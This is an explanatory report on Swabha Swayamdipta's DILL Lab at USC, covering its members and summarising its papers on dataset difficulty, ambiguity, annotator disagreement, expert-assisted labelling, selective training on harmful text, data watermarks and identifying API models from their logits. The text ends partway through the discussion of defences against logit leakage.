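# Swabha Swayamdipta's DILL Lab at USC: members, research agenda and main results

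## The lab, its members and the ideas it started from

The DILL Lab (Data, Interpretability, Language and Learning) is a research group at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles that works on natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Swabha Swayamdipta, an assistant professor of computer science, launched the lab when she arrived at USC in August 2022. The group studies language models, mostly by examining data: the examples used to train a model, the text it produces, and the questions researchers use to test it.

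A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and so can write text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. An annotator is a person who labels examples for training or testing a model, for instance by marking a post as hateful or a sentence as grammatical.

Swayamdipta received her PhD from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, advised by Noah A. Smith and Chris Dyer, according to her USC Dornsife faculty biography, *Swabha Swayamdipta*. She then worked as a postdoc with Yejin Choi at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and at the University of Washington. In November 2023 she announced an additional post as an associate director of USC's Center for AI in Society, where she studies how language technologies affect social problems.

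### Who works on what

Most of the lab's members are PhD students. Several have a second adviser, usually Xiang Ren, whose INK Lab (Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery) is also at USC. Students whom both professors advise belong to both labs.

Matthew Finlayson has had this arrangement since August 2023. He studies what can be learned about a model from its outputs, including model signatures, mathematical properties that identify which model generated a text.

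Brihi Joshi has the same two advisers and works on personalization, or how a model can adapt to the individual using it. One of her 2025 projects was ELI-Why, a benchmark of 13,400 "why" questions. Human raters found that half of GPT-4's explanations suited the school level they were meant for, compared with 79% of explanations that lay people had put together, according to the abstract in the ACL Anthology (the field's archive of papers), under *Swabha Swayamdipta*. In another project, she had a model draw on theories of personality to write plausible reasons for a person's past judgments. Adding those reasons to the person's description made the model better at predicting their opinions.

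Sayan Ghosh's current affiliation with the lab is less clear. In a July CV, Ghosh (2022) named Swayamdipta as his adviser, but his website now names only Ren. He works on evaluation and still publishes with Swayamdipta, so "collaborator" probably describes him better now. The INK Lab's alumni list covers departures through spring 2026 and doesn't include Ghosh, Finlayson or Joshi. This suggests that all three were still at USC in late 2026, though a missing name is weak evidence. The evidence for Joshi is stronger, because the Anthology's *Brihi Joshi* page lists a 2026 conference paper with both Ren and Swayamdipta on scoring the quality of explanations from models that handle images and text.

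Jaspreet Ranjit joined the lab when it opened in August 2022, with Swayamdipta as her adviser. She pairs language models with experts on social issues such as homelessness and suicide prevention. Her best-known project is OATH-Frames, a scheme for classifying online attitudes towards homelessness.

Atharva Kulkarni and Muru Zhang started their PhDs in August 2024. Kulkarni leans towards theoretical questions about how large models learn, what happens as they grow, and when they fail. He also led a study of whether the usual measures of hallucination (a model stating things that are false or unsupported) agree with human judgment. Swayamdipta and Robin Jia co-advise Zhang, who studies the internal workings of models, for example to find components that can be removed to make a model smaller.

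Xinyue Cui studied mathematics of computation at UCLA, with a minor in linguistics, and her work with Swayamdipta has focused on training data. In 2024 they had language models write new sentences to fit FrameNet, a scheme for annotating the roles that words play in a described event. The synthetic sentences helped to train a labelling system when real examples were scarce, but made no difference when they were plentiful. In 2025 Cui worked on a method that plants passages about an invented entity in copyrighted text. If a model later answers questions about that entity, the copyright holder has evidence that the model was trained on the text.

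Gregory Yauney, a postdoc, came from Cornell, where he worked with David Mimno on the effects of data curation and on rigorous evaluation. At USC he has studied micro-benchmarks, which are small selections of test questions used in place of a full benchmark.

### What the lab set out to do

According to the website of USC NLP, the university's umbrella group for language research, the lab works on automatically estimating how difficult a dataset is for a model, making pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) more efficient, and building better datasets with partly automatic methods. It also measures how well human users can interpret a model's decisions.

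This description fits the lab of 2022 better than the lab of 2026. Several of the projects above are about how to judge text that a model has already written, which "estimating the difficulty of datasets" only loosely describes. But the lab is still interested in data, as seen throughout Cui's work and in SLUNG, a training method meant to let a model understand harmful text without learning to write it.

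Swayamdipta explained the emphasis on data in an edited interview with USC's engineering school, USC Viterbi, in October 2023. She said that much of the field's progress had come from scaling up models on very large datasets, and that innovation had traditionally focused on designing better models. Her own work "leans more toward analyzing the quality of data sets". She treats data and models as a continuum and wants to know why a dataset works better for one model than for another, because the answer could guide the design of new datasets.

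Her example was hate speech. She said models of that time could easily detect slurs but struggled with microaggressions when the context was missing. She wanted to teach a model explicitly that people disagree about what counts as hateful, instead of letting whatever data it got determine the answer. She also said the lab was looking for ways to automatically identify the subsets of data that need careful human inspection.

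There is less evidence of her views on safety. In January 2026 she was the guest on an episode of the podcast Women in AI Research titled "AI Safety Beyond Benchmarks". According to the hosts' summary, they discussed inferring a model's hidden inputs from its outputs, the trade-offs between personalization and privacy, and how assumptions about model behavior can lead to harm. The conversation, by their account, centered on what evidence people need before they trust these systems. The summary is in the hosts' words, so it is a better guide to the topics than to her positions on them.

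### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta's interest in data quality predates the lab. In 2020 a large training set might hold hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, too many for anyone to read through, and researchers had little idea which ones were useful, redundant or wrong. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) found that a model's behavior on each example during training provides information about this. Recording that behavior takes little extra computation, but most people discarded it.

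Training usually goes through the whole dataset several times, and each pass is called an epoch. At the end of every epoch, the method records the probability that the model gives to the correct label of each example. After $E$ epochs, each example has $E$ such probabilities, $p_1$ to $p_E$. Their mean, $\mu$, is the example's confidence:

$$\mu = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_E}{E}$$

The standard deviation of the same probabilities, $\sigma$, is the example's variability:

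$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(p_1-\mu)^2 + (p_2-\mu)^2 + \dots + (p_E-\mu)^2}{E}}$$

Suppose a model gives the correct label of an example probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7 over five epochs. Confidence is 0.60 and variability is about 0.26. The model keeps changing its prediction, so the method calls the example ambiguous. A second example, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, has a confidence of 0.95 and a variability of about 0.03, which makes it easy to learn. A third, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, has the same variability but a confidence of only 0.05. It is hard to learn because the model is consistently wrong.

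The map plots every example, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Easy examples are at the top left, and they were the large majority in the datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped. Hard examples are at the bottom left and ambiguous ones are on the right. The cloud of points bulges in the middle because probabilities that average 0.95, for example, cannot vary widely, so only examples with middling confidence can be highly variable.

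Many of the hard examples had wrong labels. One came from WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model must decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to. In that example, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy because one of them is careless, and the dataset labeled Amy as the careless one instead of Cynthia.

To find out which region a model learns most from, the team trained RoBERTa-large, a strong model at the time, from scratch on one third of the data, chosen in different ways. They then tested it on questions from the same source as the training data and on questions from elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the datasets. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

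| Training data | WinoGrande, same source | WinoGrande, outside test | SNLI, same source | SNLI, outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 60.4 |
| Hardest third | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 62.0 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 | 92.2 | 63.5 |

Models trained on the ambiguous third did better on outside questions than models trained on the full dataset, and nearly as well or slightly better on familiar ones. Training on the third about which the model was most confident gave the worst results of those compared here, 69.4% and 83.9% on the two WinoGrande tests. Two other datasets showed the same pattern.

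The gains over the full dataset are modest, between one and two points on the outside tests in the table, and are based on three training runs per setting. (The SNLI figures are the best of the three runs, so they are all somewhat inflated.) The method doesn't save computing the first time, since someone has to train on the full dataset to find out which third is ambiguous. When the training set was less than a quarter of WinoGrande, all of it highly ambiguous, training failed and the model did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Replacing a few of those examples with easy ones fixed this but lowered accuracy somewhat on outside questions. Easy examples seem to add little knowledge, but a model may need some of them to start learning.

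### Measuring difficulty in bits

A map depends on the model used to make it, and positions on two maps are hard to compare when the datasets have different labels. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) sought a measure with a common unit. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference, a month before the lab opened.

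They start from a puzzle about encryption. If someone encrypts a set of film reviews, the text still contains everything it did before about whether each reviewer liked the film. Information in the classical sense, Claude Shannon's, does not change, because that theory allows unlimited computation, including whatever it takes to break the code. For an actual model the task has become far harder. What has shrunk is the information that the model can use. The letter $\mathcal{V}$ stands for the family of models in question, and earlier work by Xu and colleagues had defined the usable information as

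$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is how uncertain the best model in the family is about the label $Y$ when it sees no input. The second is how uncertain the best model is when it sees the input $X$. The larger the difference, the easier the dataset is for that family.

What Ethayarajh and colleagues added was a version for single examples, pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information or PVI:

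$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Computing PVI requires training two models. The model $g'$ trains on inputs and their labels. The model $g$ trains on the same labels but with an empty text in place of every input, so it can learn only how common each label is. PVI compares the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label of an example outside the training set. The average PVI over such examples estimates $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ for the whole dataset.

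With three equally common labels, the model without input gives each a probability of one third, so the first term is about 1.58 bits. If the normal model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, PVI is about 1.43 bits and the example is easy. If it gives the correct label only 0.05, PVI is about −2.74 bits. A negative value means that the model gave the correct label a lower probability with the text than it would have from label frequencies alone. Wrong labels are one possible cause, and some of the lowest-scoring examples are mislabeled. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, "Cynthia chewed." is labeled ungrammatical and scores −3.51 bits, though many English speakers would agree with the model that it is grammatical.

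The common unit is useful for comparing datasets. On three datasets with different labels and levels of difficulty, BERT, another widely used model of the period, started to make wrong predictions at about the same PVI, near 0.5 bits. The measure also reveals overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones, earlier than accuracy does. On SNLI, usable information had fallen to its lowest after ten epochs while accuracy had barely dropped, because a model assigns lower probability to correct answers well before it starts giving wrong ones. PVI scores from different models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, so an example's difficulty on CoLA depends partly on the model.

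The measure is most revealing when researchers isolate one feature of the input and compute the usable information again. On a popular hate speech dataset, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information BERT could use to predict the label. A model can do well on that dataset by spotting those words, so a high score is little evidence that it would recognize subtler abuse. This finding closely fits Swayamdipta's remark about microaggressions in the 2023 interview.

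### When a sentence has two right answers

Cartography and PVI both assume that every example has one correct label, even if the dataset sometimes has it wrong. In cartography, "ambiguous" means only that a model's predictions vary, and the sentence itself may be clear. But some sentences have two meanings, and for those any single label is a mistake.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a benchmark that uses entailment to detect ambiguity. Swayamdipta was one of the paper's nine authors, along with her former mentors Smith and Choi. AmbiEnt has 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. In a made-up example, the premise is "Anna told Beth that she had won" and the hypothesis is "Beth had won". The premise entails the hypothesis if "she" means Beth but doesn't settle whether Beth won if "she" means Anna, so the pair needs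 two labels. A disambiguation is a rewording of the premise that allows only one of these readings.

Crowdworkers judged 32% of the disambiguations by GPT-4, the strongest model tested, to be correct, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. In a practical test, Liu and colleagues found that a model that can assign several labels to one pair could flag political claims that mislead through ambiguity.

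There is little later evidence on AmbiEnt. *Correct-Detect* (2025) includes a test of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 62 pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous items. When asked whether a premise was ambiguous, the models recognized between 0% and 21% of the ambiguous cases, and mostly answered as if it were an ordinary entailment question. These figures can't be compared with the 32% to show whether models have improved, because the test used only a small part of the dataset and a different task from writing disambiguations.

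Both models are also much weaker than those of late 2026, but no AmbiEnt scores seem to have been published for the newer models. Some newer work instead tests how models handle ambiguity in conversation. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) uses ambiguous questions and database queries, and measures how often a model completes an exchange without making a wrong assumption or asking a repeated or irrelevant clarifying question. Models with private weights generally did better, but a good score would not show that a model can lay out both readings of a sentence, which AmbiEnt tests.

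## Labels and training data: disagreement, expert judgement and harmful text

AmbiEnt concerns sentences that have two meanings. People also disagree about how to label sentences whose meaning is plain, such as a rude joke that only some consider hate speech. Most datasets keep only the majority's label, which hides the disagreement. Since 2024 the lab has studied how to handle such disagreement and whether a language model can do some of an expert's labeling. It has also studied what a model should learn from text that its developer never wants it to write. The researchers don't present any of this work as an extension of dataset cartography or AmbiEnt, and most of its methods come from elsewhere. It does share their theme that one label per example may not be enough and that not all training data should be treated the same way.

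### Declining to answer when people disagree

In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) first tried the most direct remedy, training a hate speech classifier on the spread of the annotators' answers instead of the majority label. This barely helped. Each post had at most five annotators, and the classifier stayed highly confident about many posts they had disagreed on.

So they let the system abstain. It combines an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels with an estimator of how a crowd would have answered. No hate speech dataset had more than five labels per post, so they took 24 annotators who had each labeled over 2,000 posts, trained a small network to imitate each one, and combined the predictions. Natural language inference was easier because an existing dataset, ChaosNLI, had labels from 100 people for every example, and a single network could learn to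 predict their spread directly.

The system then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. One of the measures they tried is the total variation distance. If the classifier gives label $y$ the probability $m(y)$ and the estimated crowd gives it $c(y)$, then

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |m(y) - c(y)|$$

Most versions add the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. If the total is above a threshold, the system abstains.

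Suppose the classifier gives a 95% probability that a post is hateful. If the crowd estimate is 93%, the distance is 0.02, the entropy (using natural logarithms) is 0.20 and the total is 0.22. If the crowd estimate is 55%, the distance is 0.40 and the total is 0.60. If both are 50%, the distance is zero, but the entropy is 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would answer only in the first case.

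The main comparison was with a simpler rule that abstains whenever the classifier's top probability is low. On inference, Crowd-Calibrator could answer 36% of the questions at 90% accuracy, compared with 8% for the simpler rule, although the test had only 312 examples. On hate speech from familiar datasets, both methods answered about 69% of posts at 90% accuracy.

Crowd-Calibrator beat the simple rule on three unfamiliar hate speech datasets. On one of them, HateCheck, accuracy averaged over all levels of abstention rose from 57% to 73%. But Khurana and colleagues report results for the group of imitated annotators that did best on each dataset, and that group was not always the same, so some of this gain may come from choosing the group after seeing the results. The stronger result on inference probably reflects the 100 real labels per example, which few other tasks have. Their paper cites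 two of Swayamdipta's earlier studies, including one on how annotators' beliefs affect their labels, but does not cite the cartography or AmbiEnt papers.

### Nine attitudes to homelessness

Some labels need professional knowledge, and the experts' time limits how much can be labelled. For *OATH-Frames*, Ranjit, Joshi and colleagues (2024) worked with researchers from USC's school of social work to track attitudes to homelessness on Twitter. They gathered 3.1 million posts from 2021 to 2023 that contained the word "homeless". Four experts independently sorted a sample of 100 posts into categories of their own, then met to merge the categories and settle difficult cases. They repeated this with new posts until no new categories appeared, and ended up with nine, which they call frames. A post can have several frames, and more than half did.

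The team then used GPT-4 as a labeling assistant. They had it explain its reasoning, looked for places where it misread a definition, and added the experts' guidelines to its instructions. An expert checked each of its labels and deleted the wrong ones, but did not add frames that GPT-4 had missed. Checking took 29 seconds per post, compared with 187 seconds for labeling from scratch.

To measure quality they used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of correct labels that the annotator found):

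$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, on 280 posts that six people had labeled. In the experts' column, each person's labels serve in turn as the correct answers for scoring the others' labels.

| Category | What the post does | Experts | GPT-4 alone | Experts checking GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government critique | Criticizes governments, policies or parties | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
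| Money and aid | Discusses how to allocate money or resources | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Societal critique | Criticizes social norms or hypocrisy | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Solutions | Discusses remedies or charitable acts | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Personal interaction | Recounts meeting a homeless person | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Media portrayal | Discusses homelessness in news or fiction | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
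| Not in my backyard | Opposes housing or homeless people nearby | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Deserving or undeserving | Ranks homeless people against other groups | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Harmful generalization | Ascribes a bad trait to homeless people | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Filter | Expresses no public attitude | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

F1 is therefore 3 points lower with the assisted labels. The lab's *publications* page lists a 2-point drop, but the paper's figures give 3. The whole drop comes from the filter, a tenth category included in the average for posts that don't belong in the study. Averaged over the nine frames alone, the scores are 0.53 for the experts and 0.57 for experts checking GPT-4. The experts' own score also shows that the task is hard, since trained people agreed only moderately.

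Ranjit and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Flan-T5-Large, on about 8,200 of the labeled posts and had it label 2.4 million more. Posts that mentioned California, Washington or Oregon most often contained harmful generalizations. In posts that mentioned New York, arguments about money and who deserves aid were most prominent. The researchers suggest the difference arises because homelessness is more visible in California, where 68% of homeless people were living without shelter, compared with 4.9% in New York. Posts that drew comparisons with Ukrainians tended to criticize government spending, whereas those that drew comparisons with immigrants were more often nationalistic or hostile. Several frames peaked in December 2022, when Congress was debating $44.9 billion in aid to Ukraine.

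These trends depend on the accuracy of the small model's labels. Its average F1 was 0.50 on a larger test, and only 0.26 for "not in my backyard". The comparison between states uses just 12,000 posts across nine states and Washington, DC, and a post that mentions California may not come from there.

The evidence about existing tools is firmer. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, gave a score below 0.5 to most of the posts that experts had marked as harmful generalizations. Such a tool can easily miss insults that contain no slur, such as telling someone they look homeless. The paper won an outstanding paper award at EMNLP 2024, a major conference in the field.

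### Reading death records for suicide prevention

Ranjit's next project used the model in a similar role on much more sensitive data. The National Violent Death Reporting System, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, holds written accounts of suicides from coroners and police. Staff read each account and use a codebook of definitions to fill in hundreds of variables, such as whether the person had recently faced eviction. A second person checks only 5% of this work.

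In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025), which appeared at ACL in July 2026, Ranjit, Cho and colleagues first tested whether a model could apply the existing codebook. They ran Llama-3-70B on their own machines, so that no records left the team, and asked it yes-or-no questions about 50 variables. It agreed with the staff 85% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was above 90% for concrete events such as an accidental shot, but only 60% to 70% for several variables about mental health and relationships. The researchers advise against using the model to check mental health variables.

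The model's disagreements with staff were still informative. A suicide prevention expert reviewed 300 cases on six difficult variables without seeing the staff's or the model's labels. The expert found that the original label conflicted with the written account in 38% of cases where the model and staff had disagreed, compared with 13% where they had agreed. A disagreement is therefore a good reason for a person to recheck the label, but not to change it automatically, because most of the disputed labels did not conflict with the account.

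The second task was to add a variable for whether the person had dealt with legal professionals, which the system doesn't record. In a survey the team cites, 40% of attorneys had lost a client to suicide, and 65% had never received training in prevention. The method starts with a codebook that contains little more than the variable's name. The model labels five accounts and gives its reasons. The expert corrects its mistakes and explains each correction, and the model then rewrites the codebook. These steps repeat until the labels are accurate enough or the expert reaches a set limit.

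On 634 human-labeled accounts, the resulting codebook gave an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for one that three people wrote by hand and 0.57 without a codebook. It took 3.5 hours of the expert's time, while the manual version took about four weeks. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the first figure counts working hours and the second counts calendar time. The manual work also seems to have come first. Swayamdipta told USC's news service that the team searched the reports by hand before using AI (Bovitz, 2026, *Study Uses AI to Uncover a Hidden Link Between Legal Troubles and Suicide Risk*). If the same expert worked on both codebooks, the earlier work may have shortened those 3.5 hours.

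With the new codebook, the model found evidence of legal contact in 12.7% of 756,645 accounts, or about 96,000. (USC's news articles give about 10%, a figure from an earlier and smaller set of records.) Many deaths have two accounts, so this isn't a count of people. In nearly all of these cases, the model inferred the contact from something like a custody battle. Only 0.53% of accounts mentioned it explicitly. The database contains no one who had legal trouble and survived, so it can't show that legal trouble raises the risk of suicide, despite the news article's headline. Ranjit and colleagues' results are still a reason to consider training lawyers to notice when a client is at risk.

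### Understanding harmful text without writing it

Developers often remove toxic text from training data so that models don't learn to write it. But a model that has seen little toxic text is worse at recognizing it, which is a problem if the model moderates comments. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proposed SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), which keeps the text and controls, token by token, what the model learns from it. This is finer-grained than cartography, which selects whole examples.

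Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. SLUNG first uses a classifier to mark every token as high-risk ($l_i = 1$) or low-risk ($l_i = 0$). For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ (1 - l_i) \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + l_i \, f(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \Big]$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_i$. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss and high-risk tokens get $f$. In the masked version, $f = 0$. In the unlikelihood version, $f = \log(1 - p(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$.

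For example, suppose "ferrets" is a high-risk word in the sentence "My brother keeps ferrets, which are small furry animals", and each word is one token. If the model gives "ferrets" a probability of 0.2 after "My brother keeps", ordinary training gives a loss of $-\log 0.2$, about 1.61, and makes the word more likely next time. Masked SLUNG gives the word zero loss, so the model isn't trained to write it. Unlikelihood SLUNG gives a loss of $-\log 0.8$, about 0.22, which shrinks as "ferrets" becomes less likely, so training lowers the word's probability.

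The model is then trained with the ordinary loss to predict "small furry animals". "Ferrets" is still in the text it reads and is the best clue to what comes next. If the model represents that word poorly, its predictions will be poor, and training will improve the representation. So the model learns something about ferrets from the surrounding words without being trained to produce the word "ferrets".

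To test this on toxic text, Wang and colleagues started from a checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved shortly before the end of its training. They reran the rest of the training, about 4 billion tokens, after replacing some documents with Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. The posts contained 212 million tokens, of which the classifier labeled 34 million as definitely toxic and 81 million as possibly toxic. The masked version left both groups out of the loss. The unlikelihood version penalized only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalizing the possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse.

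They measured generation by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the results with Perspective API. They measured understanding by training a simple classifier on each model's internal state to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Compared with ordinary training on the same Reddit posts, both versions of SLUNG made toxic comments easier to recognize and produced much less toxic text. The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognition. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the toxic text itself must have mattered. The paper plots these results without printing exact values. The pattern held after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.

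Neither version harmed the model's predictions on general text. On harmless Reddit text, the unlikelihood version did somewhat worse than the masked version, with a perplexity of 17.91 compared with 17.14 (lower is better). Penalizing toxic Reddit posts seems to have made the model a little worse at Reddit's ordinary style.

In a second experiment, the team trained OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. The names stood in for copyrighted material that a model should know about but not reproduce.

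| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. The SLUNG models wrote "he" or "she" instead and still recalled many of the facts, though fewer than models trained the ordinary way. In the masked version, training neither rewarded nor penalized writing the names, and this was nearly enough to stop the model from writing them.

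If SLUNG's toxicity classifier misses a toxic sentence, the model learns to write it like any other text. The measure of understanding is also narrow, because a model whose internal state separates toxic from harmless comments may still respond badly to a harmful request. The experiments used one small model near the end of its training. Wang and colleagues say that only training from scratch could show whether SLUNG makes a model harder to trick into harmful output, and they lacked the computing budget for that.

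Later work by others offers some indirect support for SLUNG's token-level approach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, becomes more effective as models grow, and doesn't need perfect labels. But that filtering was meant to keep a model from acquiring dangerous abilities at all, so the paper doesn't show that a large model trained with SLUNG would still understand harmful text.

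### Invented facts as a watermark

Copyright owners may want to know whether a developer trained a model on their text. One way to find out is to plant a watermark in the text, something distinctive that a model will memorize. Earlier watermarks repeated a random string or a fixed passage, which developers can catch when they remove duplicates. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses invented facts instead, because many differently worded passages can state the same fact.

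Their main example is Heritage Pie, a fictional dish. One language model proposed lists of attributes, and the researchers took one from each: Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model wrote many different passages about the pie. An owner would hide such passages in a web page, where visitors can't see them but a program that collects text will pick them up.

To check a model, the owner compares its loss on the true watermark ("Heritage Pie is from Argentina") with its losses on 1,000 variants that name other countries or ingredients:

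$$z = \frac{\text{loss on the watermark} - \text{mean loss on the variants}}{\text{standard deviation of the variants' losses}}$$

A model that was not trained on the passages should not particularly favor Argentina. For such a model, $z$ would fall below −1.7 by chance only about 5% of the time. Cui and colleagues adapted this test from earlier watermarking research by Wei and Jia, two of the paper's four authors. They took the categories for their invented things from FrameNet and did not use cartography in the method.

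In small models trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, 256 passages were enough for a significant result. The passages got past two standard duplicate filters and a third filter that the team designed to catch watermarks, while random strings and fixed passages were each caught by at least one of the three.

The team then continued training OLMo-7B, a larger model that had already seen 2.5 trillion tokens, on 100 million more tokens with 1,000 passages about the pie. The $z$ score was −5.4, and −4.6 after instruction tuning. Many companies don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate a loss, so the researchers also asked the tuned model about the pie, which an owner could do through an ordinary API. The model gave the planted answer 76.5% of the time, far above chance.

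These conditions favored the method. A thousand passages of about 500 tokens each made up roughly 0.5% of the added text and came near the end of the model's training. A single website would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's data, and in the small models the watermark weakened as the amount of other text grew. The instruction tuning was also light, with one pass through trivia questions in the same format as the later test. Cui and colleagues expect the method to work at full scale, citing evidence that large models can learn rare facts from few examples, but they did not test this by training a large model from scratch.

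## Identifying a language model from its outputs

Matthew Finlayson, whom Swayamdipta and Xiang Ren co-advise, studies how to tell which model produced an output. Most companies offer their models only through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns outputs without revealing the model itself. Customers can't see whether a company has quietly switched to a cheaper model, and a company can deny that a harmful answer came from its system. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta have shown that a model's design leaves an identifying signature in the scores it uses to choose each token, but only people who can see those scores can use the signature.

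### The softmax bottleneck

To predict the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$. It then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, which has a row of $d$ numbers for each of the $v$ tokens in the model's vocabulary. The result is a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\ell = Wh, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2} + \dots + e^{\ell_v}}$$

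The vocabulary is far larger than the hidden vector. Olmo 3 8B, an open model, computes 100,352 logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, from a hidden vector of only 4,096 numbers, so it cannot produce most lists of logits.

A toy model with three tokens and a hidden vector of one number shows the effect. Suppose $W$ contains 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. If $h$ is 2.55, the logits are 1.40, 1.81 and 0.74, and the probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Changing $h$ changes the size or sign of the logits but keeps their proportions. The first token's logit always lies between the other two, so this model can never make the first token the most likely.

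Zhilin Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). They proved that if $d$ is too small, there is at least one context in which the model cannot match the true probabilities of the language. Newer work suggests that this has little effect on the most likely tokens. Basri and Jacobs (2026) argue this in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, and *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) includes a proof that a model with a hidden vector of two or more numbers can still give the single most likely token almost exactly the right probability. The bottleneck may therefore be hard to notice in a model's writing, but it still constrains the full list of probabilities, which the signatures depend on.

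### Why discarding unlikely tokens works

Programs that generate text usually discard tokens whose probability is below some threshold and pick at random from the rest. This improves the text, but it was unclear why it works so well. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) gave an explanation.

Suppose a model never gives a token less than 90% of its true probability. The true probabilities of the tokens that could come next add up to 1, so the model must give those tokens at least 0.9 in total. That leaves at most 0.1 for tokens that could never come next. Discarding every token the model gives a probability of 0.1 or less therefore removes all the impossible tokens, along with some good ones. The guarantee depends on a limit to how much the model underestimates probabilities, which the researchers assume but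 do not measure for real models.

They also proposed a method that uses $W$ to identify tokens whose probabilities the bottleneck could have wrongly raised. In the toy model, if no token's true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's estimate, the method rejects the first token, at 0.33, and keeps the third, at 0.17, which no threshold can do. On GPT-2, a much older model, strict versions of the method produced text closer to human writing than an ordinary threshold did, at all four model sizes. Human raters preferred the new method by only 48% to 47% at the strict setting. The method also added about a tenth of a second per token.

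### What an API gave away

The toy model's logits all lie on one line. If a model's hidden vector has $d$ numbers, its outputs fill a $d$-dimensional space inside the much larger $v$-dimensional space. Someone with enough complete outputs can count those dimensions to learn $d$, even if the company keeps it secret.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, first checked this on open models, where the count matched the known hidden size exactly. They then collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and counted between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. From this they inferred a hidden size of about 4,096, because hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the count. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the gap. The count alone supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

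They put the cost of finding the model's size at under $1,000. Mapping its whole output space takes more data, and would have cost an estimated $2,724 because OpenAI's API gave slightly different answers to identical requests.

The output space can also identify the model. An output from one checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. An auditor could use this to interpret changes in a commercial model. If the outputs change but the space does not, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the company has changed the final layer. The same check could expose a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, though the company could avoid detection by training the model slightly further.

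Finlayson and colleagues considered three defences:

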